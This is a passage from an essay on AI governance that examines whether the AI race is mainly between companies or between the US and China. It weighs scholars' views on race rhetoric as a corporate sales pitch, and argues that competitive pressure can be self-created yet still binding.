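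Much of this literature concerns China. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) finds that the race is mainly between American companies, and that politicians' accounts of a contest between nations are largely a story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, traces how companies have used that story. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2017, Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

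The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) disagrees with Ó hÉigeartaigh about China. Ferguson sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Their disagreement hardly matters for 2022 and 2023, because both think the race between companies is real. China played almost no part in the decisions of that winter. OpenAI's executives were worried about a company in their own city, and Nadella was thinking about Google.

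The structural side's best answer to the critics is that firms can profit from race talk and still face a real race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves wrote that the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as laboratories competing for a small pool of researchers. Google lost the inventors of its best technology to start-ups, and that loss didn't depend on race talk.

The critics also have a good answer, that a race can create real pressure and a convenient excuse at the same time. Arbel and Tokson write that a race may either put real pressure on laboratories or provide a "convenient alibi" to those that neglect safety. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace similarly argues that people can race hard even when going fast isn't clearly in their own interest. The fact that every laboratory hurried is therefore poor evidence that any of them had to.

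Calling a harm "structural" can also excuse the companies involved. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, an online post about these categories, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that "accident" seems to him to assign blame, as when people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. "Structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, and a company would prefer that description. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged institutional support from OpenAI, which may raise suspicion, but their conclusion is unlikely to appeal to a company looking for an excuse. They called for institutions that shift everybody's behaviour together and punish those who don't comply, and cited the Montreal Protocol, under which countries agreed to phase out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer.

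### Bound by one's own choices

Competitive pressure can be created by people's choices and still constrain them, though both sides tend to write as if it had to be either a fact of nature or an invention. Someone who takes out a mortgage chooses to do so, but two years later they really do have to make the payments. That obligation is real, but it can't be the reason they bought the house.

The Uber case already fits this pattern. The engineers were under real pressure from identifiable people, including a chief executive who was deciding whether to keep the unit and managers who judged it by how it looked next to competitors. Those people could have changed the pressure more easily than the engineers could have resisted it.

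OpenAI's code red in December 2025 fits the same description, since the real pressure came from Google, which OpenAI had itself alarmed three years earlier. The comparison with a mortgage breaks down because a borrower binds only themselves, while OpenAI's 2022 launch also changed what Google and Anthropic could realistically do, without their agreement.
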